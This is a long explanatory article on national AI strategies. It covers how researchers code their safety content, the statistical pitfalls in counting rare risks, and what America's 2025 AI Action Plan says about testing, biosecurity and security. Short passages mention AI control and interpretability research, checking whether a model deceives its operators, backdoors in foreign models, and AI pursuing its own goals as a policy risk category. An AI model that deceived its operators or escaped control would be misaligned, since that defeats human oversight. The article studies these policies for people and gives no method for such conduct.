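# National AI Strategies and Action Plans: Safety Content, Political Acceptance and Omitted Risks

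## What national AI strategies are and how their safety content can be judged

A national AI strategy is a document setting out what a government intends to do about artificial intelligence. Researchers widely regard Canada's, published in 2017, as the first, and 95 countries had one by the end of 2025. Most focus on research funding, skills, computing power and the use of AI in public services, along with some ethical principles. Some also address the possibility that AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control. It is hard to tell from the text alone how much a government intends to do about these dangers, because strategies are rarely binding.

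The definition here follows *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), which searched for strategies in 205 countries. It counted any document that was strictly about AI and covered an entire country, whether it was titled a "strategy", "action plan" or "policy framework". It excluded digital strategies with an AI chapter and documents for a single sector, such as Canada's AI strategy for its armed forces. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Global Partners Digital, 2020) defines a strategy more loosely, as a document, ordinarily from a government, that sets out its broad approach to AI.

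The narrow definition excludes some documents that may contain safety content. Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy, for example, deals with AI throughout but falls outside the definition. A government may therefore be addressing a risk that its national AI strategy omits.

### Authors, legal force and practical effect

Who writes a national AI strategy varies a good deal between countries. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), a World Bank handbook for officials, describes several arrangements. In South Korea the science ministry led the work. Egypt's cabinet set up a national council of officials and independent experts. Nigeria's communications ministry and its partners brought more than 120 people together for a four-day workshop, which produced a draft. Many governments also get help from outside bodies such as UNESCO or the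 World Bank.

A national AI strategy differs from a law, which binds those it covers. Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). A strategy also differs from an executive order, by which a US president directs federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains that such an order has the force of law unless Congress, a court or a president voids or revokes it. In January 2025, for example, President Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which contained over 100 requirements for agencies.

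UK Parliament's *White Papers* describes a white paper as a document containing a government's proposals for future legislation, sometimes with a draft bill. Safety frameworks are written by AI developers rather than governments, and describe how a company will keep its own models safe and secure. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols.

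America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows how little legal force a strategy can have. The law firm Latham & Watkins described it as "not a formally binding document", one that recommends actions for agencies to consider and requires nothing of them or of companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, lists 94 AI requirements that applied across the government as of July 2025. They come from laws, executive orders and official guidance, and none comes from the Action Plan.

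The plan had effects all the same. House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, traces several:

- **Agency tasks.** The White House science office led the drafting, after more than 10,000 public comments, and now oversees how agencies carry the plan out. On the day of publication the president also signed three executive orders on data centres, AI exports and federal purchases of AI, which do bind agencies.
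- **Budgets.** The plan includes a recommendation to invest in laboratories that scientists can run remotely. The National Science Foundation then offered up to $100 million for a network of them.
- **Later laws.** The committee called the hearing partly to prepare a renewal of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the law behind much federal AI research.

Legislation also influences strategies. The committee had already passed bills in 2024 that match recommendations in the plan, so a law that resembles a strategy may not have come from it.

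### The growth in numbers

Faveri and Bhasin give the fullest count. China and Finland followed Canada within the year, and the number of countries with a strategy rose to 49 by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 in progress. Other totals are lower. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya put the number at over 75 as of 2025, but they took it from a 2024 publication. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counted more than 80 up to mid-2025. The totals probably differ because the sources use different cut-off dates and definitions.

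Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the policy chapter of its AI Index, reports that more than half of the national AI strategies governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. It also cautions that the data track publication and should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress", which applies to every count of this kind.

### The risks at issue

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to a whole society. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of what governments discuss as AI risk is of another kind, such as the weak data privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs listed in the World Bank handbook. A government can write about these at length, and take useful action on them, without addressing catastrophic risk.

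People who worry about AI catastrophe focus on two main routes, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that someone uses AI to do deliberate harm. A model might guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus, or find flaws in a power grid's software and help to exploit them. The concern is that many more people could carry out attacks that used to need a team of experts. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

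Misuse and loss of control also need different remedies. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a pathogen with an AI model's help, but does little about an AI system that resists correction. A plan can therefore address misuse well without addressing loss of control at all.

Both worries centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and grow as these models become more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. The leading AI companies say they aim to build AGI, and some politicians have taken the prospect seriously. Peter Kyle, as Britain's technology secretary, said that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic".

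### From ethics to frontier risk to growth

A small group of technologically advanced states produced the first strategies. According to Faveri and Bhasin, these governments concentrated on research funding, talent and broad ethical commitments from 2017 to 2019. In 2018 the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, also promised to encourage industry to deal with safety, bias and misuse, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025), but safety was one of many items on the agenda. The description of Britain's 2021 strategy in *National AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, still puts growth and productivity first.

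Attention to extreme risks rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss whether frontier models would make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, and whether people could keep control of the models. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, credits the Bletchley summit with taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that companies might succeed in building AGI. The summit series led to an international scientific report on AI safety and gave companies a place to present their safety frameworks. Britain and the United States also set up government AI safety institutes to test models.

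The next full summit, in Paris in February 2025, was mostly about investment. The French government had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, reports that companies and researchers had to present their safety work in hotels around the city. The US vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Within months, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, the US government published its Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".

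Kraus attributes much of this turn to the Trump administration, but France had already begun to oppose EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when it had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. It is less clear how deep the turn went, because most of Kraus's evidence consists of summit statements, name changes and stalled bills, and relatively little comes from national strategies. Governments changed their language more than the work of their testing bodies. CAISI is still responsible for evaluating models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as the House Science Committee notes. Faveri and Bhasin observe that the newer strategies of major economies give more weight than the first ones did to safety frameworks, computing power and control over data.

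### Six questions for a plan

A document's tone is a poor guide to its content, and readers disagree even about the tone. Kraus did not find the word "safety" anywhere in the G7's June 2025 statement on AI. Stanford HAI's 2025 timeline describes what is evidently the same statement as a commitment to coordinate on AI safety and risk management.

Questions with checkable answers are more useful. The table applies six such questions to an invented sentence: "By the end of 2027 the Ministry of Technology will test frontier models for their ability to help people make biological weapons." The questions are a reading aid made for this reference, not an established scale.

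| Question | Answer for the invented sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Does it name the risk? | Yes, biological misuse. Cyberattack and loss of control are missing. |
| Is there an action? | Yes, testing. |
| Is an agency responsible? | Yes, the Ministry of Technology. |
| Is there a deadline? | Yes, though the date could mean the first test or a complete programme. |
| Is there money? | No. |
| Is there a consequence if a test goes badly? | No. The ministry could find that a model gives working instructions, and the company could release it the next day. |

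The first question is about coverage: whether and how fully a document addresses a given risk. The other five are about commitment strength: how far the document binds the government to act. A reader has to ask all six for each risk, because a deadline for biological testing does not bind the government to act on loss of control.

Most of the questions have official precedents. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* tested seven American security strategies against six desirable characteristics. The strategies had goals and specific activities, but generally lacked priorities, milestones and measures of performance, and none covered every element of resources, investments and risk management. GAO found similar results when it scored nine AI strategies and plans of the US Defense Department. All nine fully stated their goals, but none fully covered resources, and five left out risk altogether.

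A worksheet from the OECD (2026) lets governments grade themselves in a similar way. It includes questions on whether the national strategy defines responsibilities, timelines and monitoring, and has a multi-year budget line. Separate items cover AI systems that pose national security risks and autonomous AI agents, but loss of control does not appear by name. The worksheet also has no item on what happens after a bad test result. The closest item covers reporting and responding to incidents, by which time the harm may already have happened.

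The grid does not measure whether the action is any good. A ministry could, for example, meet its deadline with a useless test. The grid can also be too harsh, because in many countries the budget provides the money and a law sets the penalties, so a strategy may be the wrong place to look for either. A "no" is best read as a reason to check the budget and the law.

### Two kinds of agreement

Whether a plan is accepted is a separate question from what it contains, and "acceptance" can mean two things. One is cross-party acceptance, in which rival political parties support the plan or at least do not seriously oppose it. The other is agreement between people who worry about catastrophic AI risk and people who do not.

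An AI strategy can easily win political acceptance without having adequate safety content. In December 2024 a US House of Representatives task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu published 89 recommendations on AI, and the House Science Committee notes that many of them align with the later Action Plan. This is decent evidence of common ground between the parties, but very little evidence about whether someone who expects AI systems to escape human control would find the plan adequate.

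Parties can also agree on a risk but disagree about what to call it. According to Kraus, some Republicans suspect that talk of "AI safety" is a cover for progressive social causes. The term does sometimes include misinformation and diversity. A politician who shares that suspicion might still want the government to test whether models can help with biological weapons, as a matter of national security.

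People who are worried about AI and people who are not may back the same measure for different reasons. A worried reader might see the government testing in the table's invented sentence as the start of real control over dangerous models, while an unworried reader might accept it because it costs little and leaves companies free to release what they like. They would probably stop agreeing once someone proposed to fill in the table's last row.

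## Studies that code and compare strategies across countries

A careful reader can answer the six questions about one plan in an afternoon, but not about 95 plans in a dozen languages. Researchers who compare many countries therefore label what each text contains and count the labels. Most general statements about national AI strategies rest on this method, called content coding. It measures coverage fairly well for subjects that governments write about often, such as research funding. It does much worse on catastrophic risk, because some studies have no label for the subject and automatic labelling is least reliable on subjects that few documents mention.

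### From documents to counts

The results of these studies depend heavily on which documents they include. Faveri and Bhasin coded only 74 documents because they left out strategies they could not obtain and 11 that were not in English. They also included both old and updated versions of strategies, so a country can appear more than once.

The next step is the codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for applying them. A good entry leaves little room for personal judgment. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) describes a coding manual in which every category has a definition, inclusion and exclusion criteria, and sample text. Under an entry for biological misuse, for example, coders might include any passage on AI helping people make a pathogen and exclude passages on AI in vaccine research.

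Researchers can draw categories from the documents as they read (inductive coding) or start with an existing list (deductive coding). Inductive coding picks up unexpected themes but tends to miss those that only two or three documents mention. Deductive coding makes studies comparable, but coders find only what the list's makers thought of. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) describes one such list, the Comparative Agendas Project's master codebook of policy topics, which teams in many countries share.

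A coder then reads each document and assigns labels. Under a yes-or-no code for biological misuse, the invented sentence about the Ministry of Technology's tests gets a 1, and so does a strategy that mentions in passing that AI may raise biosecurity concerns.

Two people working from the same codebook will sometimes disagree, and a careful study measures how often. Raw agreement flatters the coders, because they would often match by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

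κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), two authors independently answered 28 yes-or-no questions about each of 36 state documents on AI in schools. They agreed on 86.3% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* follows a convention that counts a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement and anything higher as almost perfect.

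Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare subjects. If two coders each find a mention of human extinction in 5 of 100 strategies, but never in the same ones, they still agree on the other 90. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero, and the coding doesn't establish which strategies mention extinction. Even a high kappa shows only that two people applied the rules in the same way, and the rules may still be poor.

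Raw totals can mislead when the number of strategies varies from year to year. Faveri and Bhasin plotted their labels by year of publication, but 18 of the 74 strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017. Common labels therefore tend to peak in 2019 even if governments' views did not change. They note this problem and add that percentages would not help much for a year with only three strategies.

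### What 74 strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin coded the strategies inductively and by hand. They read them for recurring patterns, which they sorted into goals, approaches and principles. They then reread the strategies and copied the exact words that supported each label into a spreadsheet. For example, they gave Spain's 2024 strategy the label for increasing the number of highly skilled AI workers partly because of a passage on new university courses. Finally, they scored each strategy 1 or 0 on each label.

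| Label | Kind | Strategies, out of 74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human rights and freedoms | Goal | 23 |
| National security, law and order | Goal | 15 |

Labels for public consultation and for a focus on legislation each appear in fewer than 30 strategies. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments agree on growth and on ethical language but disagree on the measures that would put that language into practice. They warn of "ethics washing", in which a government uses ethical language without acting on it.

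The high counts are solid but unsurprising, and the low ones are easier to misread. The count of 23 covers strategies that treat human rights as a goal. The other 51 may still uphold rights as a principle, which the codebook labels separately. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that some governments address national security in separate security strategies, which their definition excludes.

The codebook, which the appendix prints in full, has no label for catastrophic risk, existential risk or loss of control. The nearest labels are "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI", "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks" and the national security goal. A strategy that promises reliable chatbots in tax offices could get the same safety label as one that orders tests of whether models can help to build a pathogen. Readers therefore cannot tell from the largest hand-coded comparison of national strategies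 how many of the 74 mention the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

The inductive method may be part of the reason. The labels came from patterns that recurred across strategies, so a subject that came up only a few times might not have become a label. Faveri and Bhasin propose adding AI safety frameworks to the codebook.

They also report no kappa or other measure of agreement between coders. Their spreadsheet of supporting quotations makes up for some of this, because another researcher could check every 1 against the quoted words. A wrong 0 would be much harder to find, because it has no quotation to check.

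### Counting words and scoring themes

Counting words takes less work. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) at the Athens University of Economics and Business measured how often ten words or word stems, among them "risk", "safe" and "ethic", occur in official AI documents from ten countries and several international bodies. "Risk" makes up 0.74% of the words in the British documents and 0.05% in the Chinese ones. They also report that AGI is not mentioned in any of the official documents they examined, which also included Russia's.

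That finding holds for an unusual set of documents. For the United States, the researchers used two memos from the White House budget office on how agencies should use and buy AI. For Britain, they used the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a bill in the House of Lords, but left out the National AI Strategy of 2021. India's list includes an information technology law from 2000. Nobody would expect procurement rules or a law of that age to cover AGI. The study also appeared in May 2025, two months before America's AI Action Plan. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether national strategies cover AGI. A document can also cover very capable AI under another name, and Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge that "AGI" has no consistent working definition.

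The word frequencies are also fragile. All the non-zero Chinese figures are multiples of about 0.046%, which would fit a text of about 2,200 words that uses "risk" once. One more mention would double the score. The study describes Chinese AI rules as focused on national security, yet its Chinese figure for "secure" is zero, probably because a search for "secure" does not match "security".

In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest flagship strategies of 56 countries. They scored each strategy on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate), based on the meaning of the text rather than particular words. They then used a clustering method to group countries with similar profiles.

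Antoine and Chalmers tested the common idea that countries follow an American, a European or a Chinese model, and found four clusters that do not fit it. France and Germany share a cluster with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, whose strategies give more weight to ethics and regulation. Italy, Denmark and Sweden are in another with the United States, Britain, Brazil and Bangladesh. The third includes China, India and Japan. The fourth is small and contains countries such as Finland and Jamaica, whose strategies touch only lightly on all eight themes.

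This is decent evidence against sorting countries into three camps. It provides very little information about safety, because none of the eight themes is catastrophic risk, misuse or even national security. A plan full of measures against biological weapons would probably be coded as regulation, if it were coded at all. Two countries can therefore appear close together on this map even if their policies on frontier models differ widely.

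The American result shows another problem with theme scores, which measure how much a document discusses a subject, even if only to dismiss it. Antoine and Chalmers used the Action Plan as the American strategy, and it landed in a cluster whose label names growth, climate and data. Yet the plan directs a federal standards agency to remove references to climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The scoring may have picked up the plan's long passages on power stations and the electricity grid, or the United States may simply resemble the rest of the cluster on other themes.

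The result also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026, which are thinner and more targeted, would put the United States in a different place on the map.

### A map of a thousand documents

The most detailed work on risk comes from the United States, where researchers have used a language model to label documents from AGORA. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University runs this archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive opened in July 2024 with several hundred documents, which people and software together screen, annotate and check. It leaves out most general laws that affect AI without addressing it. AGORA has its own tags for risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives to comply and areas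 of application.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, added a second set of labels. Its risk taxonomy divides the risks of AI into seven domains and 24 narrower categories, from toxic content and privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. This taxonomy has an advantage over a codebook derived from the documents themselves because it includes a category close to loss of control whether or not governments write about the subject.

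According to CSET, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label more than 950 documents. The total was over 1,000 by April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

Six documents are very few for a test of 24 categories. If a risk appears in about 6% of documents, a random sample of six would contain no example of it about 70% of the time. A model can therefore pass the test without having to recognise the rare risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* says that a systematic validation study is still under way and that spot checks are catching errors in the meantime.

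The first version of the map rated coverage on a five-point scale. The newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that the researchers then moved to three points, which they considered more reliable, and rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident. The three points are:

1. **No coverage.** The document does not mention the risk.
2. **Minimal coverage.** It mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, without specific measures.
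3. **Good coverage.** It sets out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

The scale partly measures length. The Ministry of Technology's sentence on testing includes an action, an agency and a deadline, which makes it too specific for a 2, but a single sentence is too short for a 3. A flat ban on a dangerous use would be hard to score for the same reason.

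In the April 2026 version, the categories covered by the most documents were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. The preliminary 2025 results had similar categories at the top and bottom, so this broad pattern seems stable.

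Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, took the 684 US federal documents from this map, dated from January 2020 to January 2026, and published the counts for each risk. These are the rows that bear most on catastrophic risk, with two others for comparison:

| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Of these, with good coverage |
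| --- | --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

If the counts are taken at face value, federal documents mention the misuse of AI for mass harm about three times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, the taxonomy's closest category to loss of control. They also treat mass harm more fully, with good coverage in 43% of its mentions, compared with 26% for AI pursuing its own goals. Ten federal documents in six years set out substantial measures on AI pursuing its own goals.

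The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some documents twice. The definition of dangerous capabilities covers both weapons development and AI systems that spread copies of themselves, which is closer to loss of control. The published table also mistakenly prints the definition of weapons and mass harm under the heading for fraud, and the definition of fraud under the heading for weapons. If the headings rather than the definitions are in the wrong place, the count for mass harm is 160 instead of 112.

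Each document counts once, so a major executive order weighs as much as the research-fellowship section of a flood-forecasting bill, which is also in the archive. The 684 documents include proposals as well as enacted laws. Of the binding documents in the whole archive, 44% are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals, according to learnbydoingwithsteven. A risk could have a high count because members of Congress kept introducing bills about it that did not pass.

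The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports two further biases. Most documents in the archive are American, largely federal, and written in English, so the map is no guide to what governments elsewhere write. The model also records coverage where a document contains only official-sounding language. Under the coding rules, a document covers "governance failure" only if it describes how oversight could fail, but the model can count a document because it uses a phrase such as "risk management". This casts some doubt on that category's high ranking.

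### Why rare risks produce false alarms

Over-labeling distorts counts most for rare risks. For example, if 50 of 1,000 documents cover a risk, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 45 documents correctly and 95 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers the risk | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not cover it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
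| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged documents, or about a third, cover the risk. Using the raw count would give a figure of 14% of documents, nearly three times the true share. Yet the classifier is 90% accurate, since it labels about 900 of the 1,000 documents correctly.

When few documents cover a risk, even a small error rate among the rest can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. If half of the 1,000 documents covered the risk, the same classifier would flag 450 of them correctly and 50 others by mistake, so 90% of its flags would be right. It would therefore work well enough for common topics such as privacy or transparency.

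A researcher who knows the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can correct the total by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate: (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. To learn these rates, researchers have to check a large sample by hand for that risk.

False alarms could make up much of the count for AI pursuing its own goals. The model flagged 38 of 684 documents, or 5.6%. Its false-alarm rate here cannot be as high as the 10% in the example, which would have produced more than 60 flags. But a rate of 3% would make about 20 of the 38 wrong if the model catches 90% of the real cases. The ten documents with good coverage are probably more dependable, because a model is less likely to wrongly detect a whole paragraph of measures than a passing mention. Hung and colleagues list fuller validation, and ways to account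 for classification errors in the totals, as future work.

One person could fix part of this in a week or so by reading all 38 documents and removing the false positives. Finding the documents that the model missed would require someone to read a good part of the other 646 as well.

The best evidence on how often models mislabel text comes from neighbouring fields. *Unmitigated?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label passages in documents from large companies with the same 24 risks. The model agreed with people more than people agreed with one another on whether a passage acknowledged any risk (kappa between people ranged from 0.43 to 0.72). For the choice of specific risks, the study measured overlap, which is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of different labels they use between them. The average overlap was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and 0.48 to 0.64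 between two people.

This is reassuring about the model but less so about the taxonomy. If two people reading the same passage share only about half of their labels, those labels are not a firm standard for judging a model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) suggests one reason for the disagreement. In a test on risk descriptions that people had already sorted into MIT's seven domains, its model matched the human choice 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches came from overlapping categories. For example, the model filed a description of how AI-generated content can spread falsehoods, discrimination and private data under misinformation, while the human coders filed it under discrimination. Either choice seems fair. The test used only texts that described a risk, so it does not show how often a model would find a risk in a document that has none.

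### Labels for America's AI Action Plan

The archive's entry for the Action Plan, ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has 14 tags for governance strategies, one for incentives to comply, and none for risks or harms. A researcher who searched the archive by risk tag would therefore not find the plan, even though the entry's summary mentions deepfakes, cybersecurity, national security assessments and biosecurity. A second editor has not yet checked the tags or the summary, so this may change.

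AGORA also records the plan as enacted by the federal government on the day it was published, although the plan has no legal force. A count of enacted documents would therefore include it along with Acts of Congress.

MIT's map includes every document in AGORA, including the Action Plan, and users can look up individual ratings in the document view of the *AI Governance Map*. A single rating is much less reliable than the totals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the scores as indicative of broad patterns, not as precise measurements. The Action Plan is also long and full of the governance language that leads the model to overstate what a document covers. For a single document, a person who reads the text and answers the six questions will produce more reliable ratings than the model.

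### Scoring emphasis and strength

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores how strongly an AI policy emphasises each of five aims, rather than only whether it mentions them. The aims are safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition policy (antitrust), and industrial policy. They wrote a scoring guide for each aim with help from experts, and used statistical text analysis to examine how well the guides fit real policies. The scores form a profile of each policy, which might show, for example, that one bill leans heavily towards export controls and another towards consumer protection.

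The authors argue that no tool of this kind could be neutral, because every scoring guide contains judgements about what matters. They publish their judgements so that users can accept or reject them. The tool does not measure whether a policy would work.

Carvão and colleagues also gave the task to commercial language models, because policymakers and analysts have begun to use these to interpret and score AI bills. They report that the commercial models make policies with quite different priorities look more alike, and that the answers vary with the model and the wording of the request. This would be a serious fault in scoring safety content, because a plan that requires tests for biological weapons might get similar marks to one that merely praises "safe and trustworthy AI". However, the researchers compared the commercial models with their own model, which they had tuned to their own scoring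 guides, so part of the gap may be disagreement about what the guides should reward.

The tool measures emphasis rather than strength of commitment, and a plan can devote ten pages to safety without giving any agency a task. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) measures commitment more directly, scoring 21 AI governance instruments on 29 risks. An instrument scores 0 on a risk if it ignores it, 1 if it refers to it, 2 if it has some provisions to reduce it, and 3 only if it also has a way to enforce those provisions. The average score was 0.64, and Franklin found almost no enforcement mechanisms.

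The step from 2 to 3 is valuable because it depends on consequences, as does the last of the six questions. The MIT scale has no equivalent. The average is harder to interpret. An instrument that dealt perfectly with biological weapons and nothing else would score 3 on one risk and 0 on the other 28, for an average of 0.10. It would look like a failure, although narrow laws are often narrow on purpose. The scores are also one person's judgement, so they are better for raising questions about particular gaps than for ranking documents.

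Other regulation may also cover what these documents leave out. Hung and colleagues compared their counts with a survey of 272 experts, who rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. For each of the seven domains, fewer than 30% of the relevant federal documents mention finance. But banks are already subject to extensive general regulation, which AGORA leaves out because it is not about AI. The counts alone therefore cannot show whether the experts are right that finance needs more attention.

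Nor does any of these scales record what governments did after publication.

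## What America's AI Action Plan of 2025 says about safety

AGORA's entry for America's AI Action Plan has no risk tags, but about a third of the plan's recommendations concern testing AI systems, securing them or keeping them from rivals. Almost none of these recommendations has a deadline, a budget or a consequence for noncompliance, and none addresses the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

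The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. It is signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Its 30 short chapters fall under three "pillars". The innovation pillar covers deregulation, research and the use of AI by companies and government. The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, electricity, chips and cybersecurity. The pillar on diplomacy and security covers AI exports, export controls, biosecurity and the testing of frontier models. Each chapter contains a brief argument followed by a bulleted list of recommended actions. There are 103 bullets in all, one of which appears twice.

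Outside a footnote, America's AI Action Plan uses the word "safety" only once, in "safety-critical", and refers instead to security and reliability. Readers therefore have to identify its safety provisions by their content. On a generous count there are 33, in seven groups.

### The seven groups

The chapter on research comes closest to addressing fears of losing control of AI. It states that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The White House proposes a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to study how models arrive at their outputs (interpretability), how to keep systems within limits even if they misbehave (control), and how to make them harder to fool with malicious inputs (robustness). Several agencies would also hold a hackathon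 in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

The plan gives a military reason for the programme, which is that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. A method that explains why a model picked a target could still help to show whether a model is deceiving its operators. But the military motive may affect which projects get money. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on the security of advanced AI, wanted the programme to include problems that industry neglects, such as how large numbers of AI agents behave together.

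Another chapter proposes building an "evaluations ecosystem". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, would publish guidelines to help federal agencies test AI for their own purposes. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would invest in sites for testing AI systems in farming, transport and health care. CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. These measures mainly concern whether AI works reliably rather than whether it is dangerous, though better measurement would help with both.

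The plan has a chapter near the end on testing AI systems for danger. In it, the White House accepts that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks. It lists cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers. It would also examine foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. The chapter also justifies testing American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. IAPS counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan, although weeks earlier it had been unclear whether the centre would survive.

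The biosecurity chapter has the firmest wording. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. The White House wants every institution that receives federal research money to use only providers that do both, with "enforcement mechanisms" in place of voluntary promises. Providers would also share data to help spot fraudulent or malicious customers.

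The main gap is that the rule doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. Many of their orders would still be screened, because a provider that wants universities as customers has to set up screening and would probably apply it to everyone. A provider that sells only to private buyers could carry on as before.

The plan builds on existing cybersecurity arrangements to handle AI incidents. NIST and CAISI would help add AI to response teams' standards and toolkits. The federal cybersecurity agency would revise its playbooks so that security officers consult AI officers and CAISI. Four sets of reviewers liked this chapter, but three of them also found it too limited. Christopher Covino of IAPS proposed a standing group to coordinate the federal response when an AI incident hits several sectors at once. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security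 (CNAS), Morgan Peirce called the measures "welcome but insufficient" and asked for joint exercises with industry before an incident occurs.

Eight bullets in four chapters of the plan concern the security of AI systems themselves. Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies would help American developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. This is relevant to misuse because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it can do, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The White House also wants technical standards for military and intelligence data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable hostile states, and a centre for sharing information about threats to AI in critical infrastructure.

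No private developer would have to meet any of these standards. Janet Egan of CNAS thinks mandatory requirements may eventually be necessary. Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS asked the administration to require contractors to use the secure data centres for military and intelligence work, including model training. Almost all the threats on the list come from outside the AI system. *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), calls this "an impoverished threat model" because it leaves out the system itself as a possible source of trouble.

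Export controls are the last group, and the least clearly about safety. The Commerce Department would explore features that verify an advanced chip's location, work with intelligence agencies to watch for smuggling, and restrict chipmaking machines and their components. Keeping chips from hostile states could reduce misuse. It could also give American developers a lead that they might use to proceed more cautiously, though the White House does not ask them to. The White House also does not explain which chips China may buy. It had just reversed its position on one of them, Nvidia's H20, and Onni Aarne of IAPS took the vagueness as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

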